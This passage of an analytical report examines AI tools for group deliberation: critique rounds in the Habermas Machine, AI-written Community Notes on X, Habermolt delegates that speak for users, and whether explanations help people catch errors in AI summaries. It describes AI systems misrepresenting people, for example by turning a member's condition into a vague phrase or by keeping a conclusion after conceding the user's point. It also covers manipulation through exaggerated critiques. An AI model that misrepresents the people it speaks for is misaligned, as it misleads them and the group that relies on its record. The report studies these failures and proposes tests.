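The preference figures give some support to the first interpretation. If minorities were 29% of participants and all of them chose the revision, about half of the majority must also have chosen it for the total to reach 66%. Many people therefore seem to have accepted a text that moved away from their side. The extra weight also did not turn groups towards the minority position overall, since the original majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the original minority in 20–26%.

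A group that wants to give minorities extra weight could also do so openly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that organisers can change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. Members could then debate how much extra weight is fair, instead of letting it depend on who writes critiques.

### An objection that becomes a vague phrase

Suppose the first winning statement in the parking assembly is "The assembly supports removing city-centre parking." One of the six writes, "I can only support this if disabled drivers keep reserved bays near the shops and surgeries." The machine revises the statement to "The assembly supports removing city-centre parking while taking everyone's access needs into account."

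The critique clearly changed the text, but the condition is gone. The council could remove every reserved bay, run an hourly shuttle bus and still say that it had taken access into account. The member can check for this problem by asking what the new phrase would stop the council from doing, which in this case is very little.

The selection process may favour vague phrases. In the earlier vote, 33 of the 40 members supported keeping reserved bays and seven did not. If the seven prefer the vague version and the six prefer the specific one, the other 27 will decide between them, although most have little at stake. If the model predicts that these 27 prefer the vague version, the specific one may lose the simulated election and never reach the members.

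This failure would not show in members' preference for the revision or in its position on the scale. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the Habermas Machine experiments, arguing that the results cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or were given an acceptable enough framing. The paper proposes testing whether participants have integrated one another's perspectives, though it does not call the results wrong.

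### Four ways to change the text

Members can control a statement through written criticism, but they could also edit it directly, write rival drafts or vote on amendments.

| Form of control | Who holds the pen? | Can members undo a change? | Can a member see what became of an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criticism | The AI | Only by returning to the whole earlier text | Only by comparing the texts, unless the system reports back |
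| Direct editing | Whoever edits last | Yes, if the software keeps old versions | Yes, in the edit history |
| Rival drafts | The author of each draft | Yes, if the earlier draft stays in the contest | Partly, from how her draft ranks |
| Votes on amendments | The proposer, subject to a vote | Yes, by voting again | Yes, from the recorded vote |

Criticism requires the least from members because they can say what is wrong with a sentence without knowing how to fix it. This helps people who find writing difficult, but it leaves the AI to interpret their objections.

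With direct editing, one of the six could add "provided that disabled drivers keep reserved bays" herself. But one of the seven opponents could delete it a minute later, and among 40 people the most persistent editor might win. Letting only one person edit avoids this. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before sharing them with the group. The facilitator would then control the wording, and members would need to see those edits too.

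Rival drafts let members challenge the whole approach of a statement. *Habermolt* calls its version "bring-your-own-statement", though a member's AI agent writes the draft. Members can also edit or withdraw their own opinion, or ask the agent to rewrite it, and any edit triggers a new count. Members can therefore object at any time, but every result is provisional. A council could adopt the winning statement on Monday and find a different one ahead on Tuesday. Rival drafts also win or lose as a whole, so the six would need to write a complete statement that others liked, even if they wanted to change only one clause.

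An amendment lets a group vote on a disputed clause separately. The assembly could pass the words about reserved bays by 33 to 7, and nobody could then replace them with "access needs" without another vote. This is slower, and the rules on who may propose and approve amendments matter a great deal. Amendments that are popular separately can also conflict. If members also voted to plant trees along the entire kerb, there would be no room for the bays, so someone would have to check the finished text for conflicts.

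A group can combine these methods. The AI could use written criticism to improve the draft, and members could then vote on any clauses still in dispute.

### Weaknesses of the critique round

The first draft affects what people criticise. If it proposes removing the parking, members will probably write about exceptions and dates, and a member who thinks the real problem is poor bus services may not mention it. The revision also builds on the winning draft. However, the model receives the original opinions again, so it could still restore a point about buses that someone made at the start.

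Members may also gain by exaggerating. Suppose a member would be happy with reserved bays within 200 metres of the shops, but writes, "I will oppose any plan that removes a single space." The model might weaken the whole plan to satisfy her. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere, and warn that some may learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. They call for research and red teaming, in which testers try to exploit a system.

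The voting rule limits the benefit of exaggeration because it ignores how strongly members feel. But a member's exaggerated critique can still change what the model writes and the ranking it predicts for that member. The real vote at the end is another check, because members can choose the earlier statement if the revision has moved too far.

Nobody appears to have published a test of exaggerated critiques. The closest evidence concerns the opinions people submit at the start. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that insincere contributions could sway AI-written consensus statements, particularly when opinion was evenly split.

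*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) addresses the related problem of authors exaggerating or omitting facts to influence an AI's search summaries. Its proposed scoring rule gives sources more influence when their reports agree with other sources in informative ways. The paper proves that, in its model, an author's best strategy is then to check facts and report them honestly. This rule would be difficult to apply to a critique round, because a search summary contains claims that are true or false, while a critique often expresses what someone is willing to accept. The six might agree with few other members and still be sincere.

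The experiments stopped after one critique round. Since the revision tends to move towards the minority, the majority might object next, and a single round cannot show whether the text would eventually settle or keep shifting between the two sides. If the machine introduces a mistake in the revision, members cannot correct it. They can only reject the whole revision and return to the earlier version.

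### Crowd revision on X

The social network X has deployed a system that can revise an AI's draft many times. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who normally disagree find it helpful. X says its own teams cannot edit the notes.

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these systems, which they built at the company SpaceXAI. In four weeks of June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that volunteers' ratings made public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that, from September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI-written notes became public,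 compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. Raters' most common criticism of the AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

Volunteers can reject these notes but do not edit them. The software revises them itself, reconsidering a note after one hour and again after three if it is not yet public. According to Miller and colleagues, the June revisions covered about 36,600 posts. The software submitted new notes on 1,363 of them, and 78 of those posts gained a public note as a result. The software also deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few early raters can get a note deleted.

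X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, are closer to a critique round. An AI writes a draft, and volunteers rate it and can suggest changes. The AI then considers whether to produce a new version. In a launch statement reported in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), X said the system "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement". Volunteers' ratings therefore determine whether a note becomes public, but the AI controls its wording. Unlike participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, volunteers are told whether the system has accepted or rejected their suggestion.

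De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026. They covered 10,600 posts, or about 1.8 versions per post. What people asked for made a large difference to whether the AI acted on it:

- It incorporated 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source.
- It incorporated 31.3% of suggestions about wording or format.
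- It incorporated 4% of suggestions that objected to the use of AI.
- It incorporated 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a personal or moral judgement.

Ignoring moral judgements may be reasonable in a fact-checking note, but it would be a serious fault in a group statement, whose main point could be a judgement such as "it is unfair to shut disabled people out of the centre". The low figure for objections to AI is unsurprising, since rewriting a note cannot satisfy someone who wants no AI involved.

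Later versions were more helpful than first drafts on average, though scores often fell between versions before rising again. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three. Repeated revision may explain this, but the notes revised most could also have started out weaker, because the system replaces unhelpful notes more readily, and weak drafts have more room to improve. De and colleagues also found that notes improved less after suggestions from raters with more extreme political leanings.

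Despite these gains, only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The comparison is not entirely fair, because 76.5% of the posts with Collaborative Notes had no other kind of note and may have been harder to check or less widely seen. Collaborative Notes also had too few raters. The median note had five across all its versions, while Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings to become public.

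Many raters also did not come back to see the result. Where a note had at least two versions, 40.9% of the people who had rated the first also rated the second, and by the fifth version only 21.7% remained. De and colleagues recommend notifying earlier raters when a new version appears and carrying over some information from their previous ratings. Following up is easier in an assembly, because its members are usually still in the room. The facilitator can show the six members the phrase about "access needs" and ask whether it resolves their objection.

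## Correcting how the AI represents one person

A group statement can be wrong because the system misread a single member. In the Schulze count with nine people, the model took "the same rule should apply to everyone" to mean that two members opposed reserved bays, and "Remove all the parking" then won the count. The other seven could not have found this mistake by reading the statement, because it concerned other people's views.

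The two members could have found the error only if the system had shown them their predicted rankings. To fix it, they would have needed a way to change those rankings, and the system would have had to run the count again. Even then, the compromise with reserved bays would have won only if both members had corrected their rankings.

### How Habermolt represents a user

Habermolt, the platform for AI delegates, lets users make such corrections. Suppose a resident called Nadia signs up. According to *Habermolt*, the process works like this:

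1. The delegate interviews Nadia in a casual chat about her values.
2. It writes whatever seems worth keeping into a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation it joins.
3. On a schedule that Nadia sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where its memory seems sufficient, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences for her. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her on the topic first.
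4. It ranks the draft statements for the count that picks a winner.
5. Once a week, Nadia receives an email about one of the delegate's recent actions. A language model has compared each action she has not reviewed with the memory, and the email leads with the one most likely to misrepresent her.
6. A link in the email takes her to a page where she can revise the opinion, which triggers a new count.

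The misreading can begin in the interview. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), Low and Duys give an example from a deliberation about banning social media for under-15s on the platform they built. A parent will lean towards a ban if asked about children's mental health, but against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The weekly email cannot catch this kind of mistake, because it checks the delegate's actions against the memory. If the memory records that Nadia "opposes special treatment for any group of drivers", an opinion against reserved bays will match it and look safe.

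The platform's instructions may add another distortion. They require the model to open each opinion with a clear claim and forbid words such as "however". These rules suit someone with a firm view, but they make a conditional view, such as "I'd back it if disabled drivers keep their bays", hard to express. Users' correction requests fit this explanation. Some toned down claims that were too strong. One user, for example, changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that the delegate had left out. One user found the text unreadable and asked for something simpler. But these patterns come from only 15 requests, and about half followed an email in which the researchers had picked out risky opinions for users to review.

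### Opinions that sound alike

Delegates that write without consulting their users tend to produce similar opinions. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. Between opinions in the same deliberation, it averaged 0.745 for 766 opinions that delegates wrote from memory and 0.649 for 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

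Some users run their own delegates outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, but these delegates' opinions were just as alike (0.747). Delegates with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions either, and if anything, theirs were slightly more typical.

This suggests, but does not prove, that the delegates were filling gaps with whatever a language model would usually write on the subject. The interview group had only 33 opinions, and people who agree to an interview may already hold more distinctive views. Opinions should also be similar when users agree with one another. The comparison does not include users' own ratings of whether the opinions were accurate.

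Research on digital twins, which are models set up to answer as a particular person would, supports this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a large test in which twins given a full profile of a person had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for twins given nothing about the person. Random guessing scored 0.629, so nearly 90% of the full-profile twins' improvement over guessing came from general knowledge of how people answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

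An AI is most likely to misrepresent people whose views do not fit the usual pattern. In one test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), conservatives tended to oppose price regulation, and their digital twins exaggerated this tendency. A conservative who supports a particular regulation would therefore have more reason than most to check what her delegate said.

### Few users revised anything

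Only eight (about 9%) of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted on Habermolt had ever revised one. This count would not include anyone who corrected the delegate's memory instead. The paper also reports that 82% of opinions were never revised. The remaining 18% seems high for only eight people, so perhaps those eight were very active, or perhaps the figure includes updates that delegates made by themselves.

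Researchers sometimes send interviewees their transcripts to check. In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, 22 of 51 people replied to such a request, and 16 of them made changes. That is 31% of everyone contacted and 73% of those who replied. People who spot a mistake are probably more likely to reply, so the share of transcripts that needed correcting may lie between the two figures. These results are only loosely comparable to Habermolt, because the interviewees were asked directly about a conversation they had taken part in, while a Habermolt user may not know that her delegate has joined a deliberation.

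The figure may be low because users read their delegate's opinions and found them accurate, or because they never looked. Others may have seen a mistake but decided that fixing it was too much work, or tried and given up. In three of the 12 cases where users asked their delegate for a rewrite, they saved no version. One of these users had objected that central planning failed in the USSR. The delegate conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user left.

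Low and Duys argue that nobody bothers to check a delegate if the deliberation will not change anything, and Habermolt's results did not bind anyone. If they are right, more people would check a delegate that was helping to decide their rent. That is plausible, but it means the 9% figure is weak evidence of how people would behave in a real public consultation. The users were also early adopters of an experimental platform, and the researchers did not interview those who never revised.

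Researchers could narrow this down with a simple study that has a random sample of users, including some who had never revised anything, rate a random sample of their own delegate's statements. The statements have to be random because the weekly email selects risky ones, which would make delegates look worse than they are. If users who had never revised an opinion rated 95% of the statements as accurate, satisfaction would be a good explanation. If they rated a third of them as wrong, the platform's logs could help explain why they had not acted. Users who never opened the review page were probably not paying attention, while those who started an edit and abandoned it probably found it too difficult. Researchers could also test the effect of stakes by comparing deliberations that feed into a real decision with deliberations that do not.

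In such a study, the researchers should ask each user to write down her own view before they show her the delegate's version. A user who simply reads her delegate's opinion and agrees may be accepting an answer she never gave, as people did in the choice experiments by Wu and others.

### Letting members correct their predicted rankings

The Habermas Machine's users are present, but it can still predict their rankings incorrectly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues doubt that any model will predict people's preferences perfectly, so they want members to see and correct the predictions during the deliberation. The interface in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) has a "Disagree with prediction?" button for a similar purpose.

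In the parking example, each of the two misread members would see the ranking "keep all the parking; remove it all; remove it but keep reserved bays". They would swap the last two options, and the machine would run the count again. This takes seconds with three drafts, but checking a list of 16 would be almost as much work as ranking the drafts from scratch, which the predictions are meant to spare members.

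Tessler, Evans and colleagues also suggest that the system could ask a member a clarifying question when it is unsure about her preferences. For example, it could ask, "Would you rather lose all the parking, or keep a few bays for disabled drivers?" This requires much less effort, but it only helps if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. A model that confidently misread "the same rule should apply to everyone" would not ask what she meant.

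Showing people a prediction may also influence them. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered people's recorded answers and later asked them what they had originally said. When people missed an alteration, their later answer moved towards the false record 68% of the time, while only 19% of the answers left alone changed at all. A member who sees a wrong ranking under her own name might come to believe it. Asking her to rank two or three drafts before showing her the prediction would reduce this risk.

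### What makes a delegate faithful

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that requiring a delegate to say exactly what the person would have said is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because wording often makes no difference. If Nadia would have written "please keep the bays" and her delegate writes "the bays should stay", the group's decision will probably be the same. It is too lenient because small differences at each step of a discussion can add up to a different outcome.

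They propose judging delegates by results instead. A set of delegates is faithful if the group process leads to outcomes that are just as good for the members, on average, as the outcomes the members would have reached themselves. The paper expresses the shortfall as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

gap = the maximum, over all τ and Q, of L(E[Q(outcome with the real members)], E[Q(outcome with the delegates)])

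Here τ is the process that turns people's contributions into a decision, Q measures how good an outcome is for each member, E is the average over chance variation, and L is the size of the difference. A gap of zero means the delegates are faithful for every process and measure considered. Exact copies of the members would always meet this standard, and so would delegates that differ from them only in ways that do not affect the outcome.

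Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from 1,662 discussions with an early version of the Habermas Machine's procedure. They trained models to take a participant's opinion and the draft statement and write the critique that participant would have written. Then they replaced either one person's critique or everyone's with the models' versions, and had the machine revise the statement.

In one example, a participant supported a tax on the wealthy but warned that the rich would leave the country if the tax was too severe. The larger trained model agreed with the draft and added the same warning. The smaller trained model left out the warning and wrote that the draft captured the issue well.

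Replacing one person with a language-model delegate made little difference to the revised statement. When another language model compared the results with the originals, even the weakest delegates scored only 13% below the best possible score. This gap grew to 30% when the researchers replaced everyone. With the trained models, predicted agreement with the final statement hardly fell in either case. However, a model made those predictions, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the most solid test of a representative is whether people endorse it. They built the delegates for simulations and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

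Replacing one person has a small effect because the machine tends to disregard critiques that are unlike the others, as Jarrett and colleagues observed. If the machine would have ignored Nadia's point about reserved bays anyway, a delegate that never mentions the bays produces the same outcome and counts as faithful. The definition measures only whether a delegate changes the result, so it cannot detect that the process would also be unfair to the real Nadia. She may also care about what is recorded in her name, even when it does not affect the outcome.

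The larger effect of replacing everyone matters for platforms like Habermolt. One misreading can have little effect on a group's result, but delegates with the same tendencies may misread many people in the same direction. Nadia can correct her own delegate, but the result will barely change unless others correct theirs.

### How far a correction should spread

Suppose Nadia's delegate has joined 12 deliberations about transport with the mistaken note in its memory. She finds the error in one of its opinions and fixes it. The platform then runs a new count for that deliberation, but it counts rankings, not opinions, so the result can change only if her delegate's ranking changes too. Users can also edit rankings, but *Habermolt* found only one ranking on record per delegate in each deliberation, which suggests that hardly anyone did.

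If the correction also reaches the memory, as it usually did, the delegate will use it in future deliberations, but the other 11 opinions do not change. The memory is one block of text, and the platform has no record of which part shaped which opinion, so it cannot find the contributions that are based on the mistake. Nadia would have to look for them herself, which would take longer the more active her delegate has been. The paper recommends splitting the memory into separate entries and linking each entry to the contributions it influenced.

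Automatic correction would need something more, because Nadia might have edited the opinion for a different reason. Perhaps the delegate described her view correctly in May, and she changed her mind in June after talking to a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. Habermolt cannot tell these cases apart. The paper suggests asking users at the time of the edit whether "my agent got this wrong" or "I have changed my mind". The answer could then determine what happens next, for instance as follows:

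| | The delegate got her wrong | She changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Delete the mistaken entry | Add the new view with a date |
| Opinion in this deliberation | Replace it and mark the old one as an error | Replace it and keep the old one as her earlier view |
| Related opinions elsewhere | Show her a list and offer to correct them | Leave them unless she wants to update them |
| Deliberations that have closed | Run the count again and publish any difference | Let the result stand |

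Interview researchers already make a similar distinction. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, 15 people checked their transcripts and three made small changes. The researchers accepted only changes that clarified what the person had said, not ones that added something new. A deliberation should accept new views, since changing one's mind is part of its purpose, but it can label them as new.

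Users will not always know which label applies. Someone who has read her delegate's opinion several times may forget what she thought before. Others may be tempted to claim an error falsely because doing so would reopen a result they dislike. A dated transcript of the original interview would help in both cases. If Nadia said in May that she wanted the bays to stay, the delegate misrepresented her. If the interview didn't cover disabled access, the delegate had no basis for its opinion, and the platform should treat that opinion as an error even if Nadia had no view on the bays at the time.

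## Whether explanations help people notice errors

Members can correct a summary only if they notice an error in it. Organisers hope that explanations will help them do so, but explanations could also just make people more willing to accept whatever they read.

Suppose a member of the parking assembly receives two summaries of the same day, one of which leaves out the condition about disabled access. She might trust the AI and accept both, or distrust it and reject both, but either way she has failed to tell the good summary from the bad one. Accepting the bad one is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. A useful explanation would make her more likely to reject the bad summary without making her less likely to accept the good one.

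Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure whether people notice errors, they need both correct and incorrect outputs, and must know which are which.

### Trust in a result arranged in advance

An experiment at MIT shows how an explanation can raise undeserved trust in a result. For *AI and Collective Decisions*, researchers asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. To study "losers' consent", or whether people accept a decision they voted against, the researchers told every participant that each decision had gone against them.

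The experiment had four groups of 42 to 48 people. Two groups had talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions in an earlier session. One of these groups and one of the other two saw a map of interviewees, on which a language model had placed each person by their predicted support for the proposal. Participants could click on people to read and hear excerpts from their interviews. On average, they opened four profiles and listened to about six minutes of audio. The groups without the map only voted and saw the result.

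The researchers chose which interviewees appeared on the map so that it would match the result each participant was given. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage were told that the proposal had failed, and saw a crowd whose average predicted support was 41 out of 100. Opponents were told that it had passed, and saw a crowd with an average of 63. The researchers considered changing interviewees' scores instead, but worried that participants would lose trust if a score did not fit what the person said. Anyone who checked a single profile would therefore have found an opinion that a real person had given.

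Among people who had not taken the interview, those who saw the map scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on understanding the decisions and 0.71 higher on trust. That gain in trust would place an average participant above about 76% of those who had not seen the map. Among people who had taken the interview, the gain in trust was only about 0.18, perhaps because they felt more invested in the process and were more disappointed to lose. The map did not measurably change anyone's position on the proposals.

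The understanding score came from statements such as "I understood how the proposal decisions were made." People who saw the map agreed with this more strongly, by about 1.1 points on a questionnaire that mostly used seven-point scales. But the researchers had fixed the decisions, so these people did not know how they were made.

An explanation can therefore raise trust in an outcome that someone arranged in advance. A council that wanted support for removing parking could do the same by choosing which residents to quote, without inventing any quotations.

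In follow-up interviews, one participant who had not seen the map called the process "rigged". Another, who had seen it, wondered whether the vote percentages were real. Hearing their own recording reassured them, although it was not evidence that the vote count was genuine.

The study did not test whether people could detect errors. Every result was rigged, so the researchers could not compare reactions to honest and dishonest ones. The paper also does not report how often people used the map's "Disagree with prediction?" button, which might have provided a small test. The model put interviewees on the correct side of a proposal only 82% of the time, so many of them had a reason to use the button. If misplaced people had clicked it more often than correctly placed people, that would have been evidence that they noticed the error.

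### Right and wrong advice about used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did include wrong advice. Its 240 participants, who had experience of buying or assessing used cars, judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, specifications and advice from a language model, GPT-5.1, and half also saw a written explanation of the advice. The researchers selected the cars so that the advice was right three-quarters of the time, as judged by three automotive experts.

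People accepted correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without (69.9%). They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In a typical set of 12 correct and four wrong pieces of advice, people with explanations would accept about nine of the correct ones instead of 8.4, and reject about 1.5 of the wrong ones instead of 1.6.

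Overall accuracy improved slightly because participants agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right. They would still have done better by accepting all of its answers. They judged between 62% and 67% of the cars correctly, depending on what they saw, while the AI judged about 75% correctly.

Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. This made them less likely to reject wrong advice (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The drop came from cases where the two verdicts agreed, in which people caught 25.0% of the errors, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall advice. They seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when the verdicts matched.

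A commissioner could create the same false reassurance by announcing that two AI checks had found a summary accurate. Both verdicts in the experiment came from the same model, and two checks by one model may miss the same errors.

The experiment is limited as evidence about summaries because judging a car's price takes expertise, whereas members of an assembly know what they said. Participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn when to doubt the AI. But the result fits earlier research. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's decisions but explanations brought no further improvement. They also cite an experiment in which showing people how a model worked could make them less likely to notice its large errors.

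### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. This is one possible reason why explanations so often fail. Many describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Such a description may be accurate and still give a person no way to tell whether the answer is right.

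For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the route is quicker than finding it, and the person can catch the AI's mistakes even if the AI makes more of them than the person would.

Fok lists 29 tests from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 tests, 21 showed no such improvement. The remaining three did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. This pattern depends on Fok's own classification of which explanations allowed verification.

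Provenance links are more like the route through the maze than the highlighted words, which may be why they helped readers so much in the experiment with medical notes.

The maze also shows the limits of links. If the drawn route hits a wall, the person knows that this route is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, a bad quotation shows that the AI has failed to support its claim, but support may exist elsewhere in the transcript. Omissions are even harder to notice because they have no link to check. A reader who checks every link and finds no errors may become more confident in a summary that leaves out six people.

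### Summaries that change readers' opinions

A summary can also influence the person who is checking it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people in the United States a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of these results, but the researchers had told the model to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

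The summaries shifted people's attitudes toward the side each summary presented by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. The effect was modest, but the summaries added no information to the page and changed only what stood out. Participants could have noticed that half of the argument was missing by reading the results below the summary, and they spent about as long on the page as people who saw no summary. Only the summaries about harms clearly affected support for a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk.

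These one-sided summaries resemble a parking summary that gives the case for removing the spaces but omits the case for keeping some. If reading the summary shifts a member's opinion towards it, it may then seem to represent her quite well. The researchers did not ask whether people noticed the slant. They also measured attitudes within minutes, so the effect may have faded later.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether people recognise this kind of influence. They asked 278 people to consider buying a friend four products, including a camera and a dog lead. For each product, participants rated the description, then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and rated the product again. They then saw the other source and gave a final rating. The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers had reversed the judgements in some,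 so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

AI summaries shifted people's opinions by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and had much more influence when they came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the two sources conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews, so reading the original material helped correct a misleading first impression. The experiment required everyone to read the reviews, but in practice a council officer with a summary may never open the transcript.

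After each product, participants ranked the sources by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them. This analysis was exploratory, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, since someone may know that a summary swayed her and still consider it unhelpful. Still, the result suggests that organisers should not rely on members to report how much a draft has influenced them.

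Most people did not ask for more information when the summary and the reviews contradicted each other. Participants indicated that they had enough information to decide in 80.6% of these responses, compared with 89.3% when the summary and the reviews agreed.

Neither experiment used a summary of a deliberation. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment closer to this case, in which AI summaries of polarised social media discussions led readers to wrongly believe that opinion was balanced. A council that made this mistake about the parking debate might look for a compromise between two equal camps when the split was 34 to six.

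### Groups compared with individuals

All of these experiments tested people who read and judged alone. Members of an assembly can compare notes and remind one another of things they have forgotten, but they can also persuade one another to accept a mistake.

*Better Together?* compared people working alone with people working in groups, although its AI system scored job-seekers and did not write summaries. The system was designed for Austria's public employment agency to predict people's chances of finding work, but the agency never put it into live use. Twelve people studied it alone and 31 others studied it in eight groups. None had technical knowledge of AI. They received a set of 36 cards, each with a question about the system and an answer, and used them to complete four tasks about a fictional job-seeker, such as finding out whether he could appeal against a decision.

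People working alone answered about three out of four questions correctly on average, compared with about two for people in groups. Several of those working alone calculated the job-seeker's exact score, which no group managed. Groups sometimes lost their train of thought or settled for a guess. But group members also shared out the reading, explained difficult cards to one another and discussed what the system would mean for real people. Those who worked alone often said they missed this exchange.

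The comparison between individuals and groups was uneven. Individuals had 20 minutes for the tasks, while groups had 15 because they needed time for a joint decision. Nearly all of the individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. The study also had few participants, so it is better evidence of how groups use explanations than of how well they perform.

Results differed between groups, however. In one group of staff from the employment field, who knew and trusted one another, everyone completed all four tasks. The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble, and some of their members gave up. One said, "I'm too stupid for that." Such a system would score job-seekers, so the explanations worked least well for the people with the most reason to challenge it.

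People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to what they understood. Most gave the same rating before and after reading the cards, even though many said they had learned a good deal. One group member chose the top rating both times but completed only two of the four tasks.

In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people met in a chatroom and made decisions with an AI's help. Working in a group had little effect on understanding. Neither study settles whether a group would catch more errors in a summary of its own discussion.

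A group could catch errors more often than a single person, or less often. Suppose five members read a flawed summary and each independently has a 40% chance of noticing the flaw, roughly the rate at which people rejected wrong advice about cars. The probability that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, but the probability that a majority notices is only 32%. The group will therefore do very well if a member who sees the flaw can convince the others, but worse than a single person if everyone sticks to their first opinion and the majority decides.

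The group cannot solve this by rejecting every summary that someone doubts. If each member also has a 30% chance of objecting to a good summary, at least one of the five will object to it 83% of the time. The others need a way to tell a sound objection from a mistaken one. Fok connects verification to research on group problem-solving, where a person with the right answer to a maths puzzle can persuade the rest by showing why it is right. In an assembly, a link to the transcript could help a member persuade the others in the same way. It might do little for a member who has no doubts, but it would let the member who remembers the condition about disabled bays prove that someone stated it.

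### A test with planted errors

Researchers could test whether an explanation helps people notice errors in summaries by planting errors. They would start with summaries of a real deliberation that facilitators and participants had checked carefully, then insert one error into half of the summaries. They might delete a point that only a few people raised, drop a condition, add a claim that nobody made or change "some members" to "most members". The altered summaries should be as fluent and as long as the others, so that nobody can identify them by style or length.

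Members of the deliberation would then read good and flawed summaries in random order, some with explanations and some without. For each one, they would say how much they trusted it and whether they would accept it as a record of the discussion. If they rejected it, they would mark the part they thought was wrong, because someone may reject a flawed summary for a reason unrelated to the flaw. The researchers should not tell them how many summaries contain errors or where to look, which would make the task harder than the test with medical notes.

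The two figures that matter are the share of flawed summaries that members reject and the share of good ones they accept. The table gives invented results for 100 flawed and 100 good summaries.

| | Average trust (1–7) | Good summaries accepted | Flawed summaries accepted | Flawed summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.2 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| A description of how the AI works | 5.4 | 80 | 70 | 30 |
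| Links to the transcript and a list of unused remarks | 4.2 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Describing how the AI works raises trust by more than a point but doesn't make members better at telling good summaries from flawed ones. They accept ten more of each, so the gap between the two acceptance figures stays at ten in the first two rows. A questionnaire alone would make the description look like a success. With the links and the list of unused remarks, the gap grows to 40, although average trust is no higher than with no explanation.

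A single accuracy figure could hide this. Suppose that in normal use, 90 of every 100 summaries are good and ten are flawed. Without an explanation, members would judge 67 correctly, accepting 63 good summaries and rejecting four flawed ones. With the description, they would judge 75 correctly but reject only three flawed ones. Accuracy would rise, but one more flawed summary would reach the council. The experiment with used cars showed a similar pattern, though its small fall in errors caught may have been due to chance.

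Researchers would need to report each type of error separately, because links may help people find invented claims but not omissions, and an average would hide the difference. They should also report separately on members whose remarks they had deleted from the summary. If the six who raised disabled access notice that it is missing and the other 34 do not, the assembly depends on those six being present and willing to speak.

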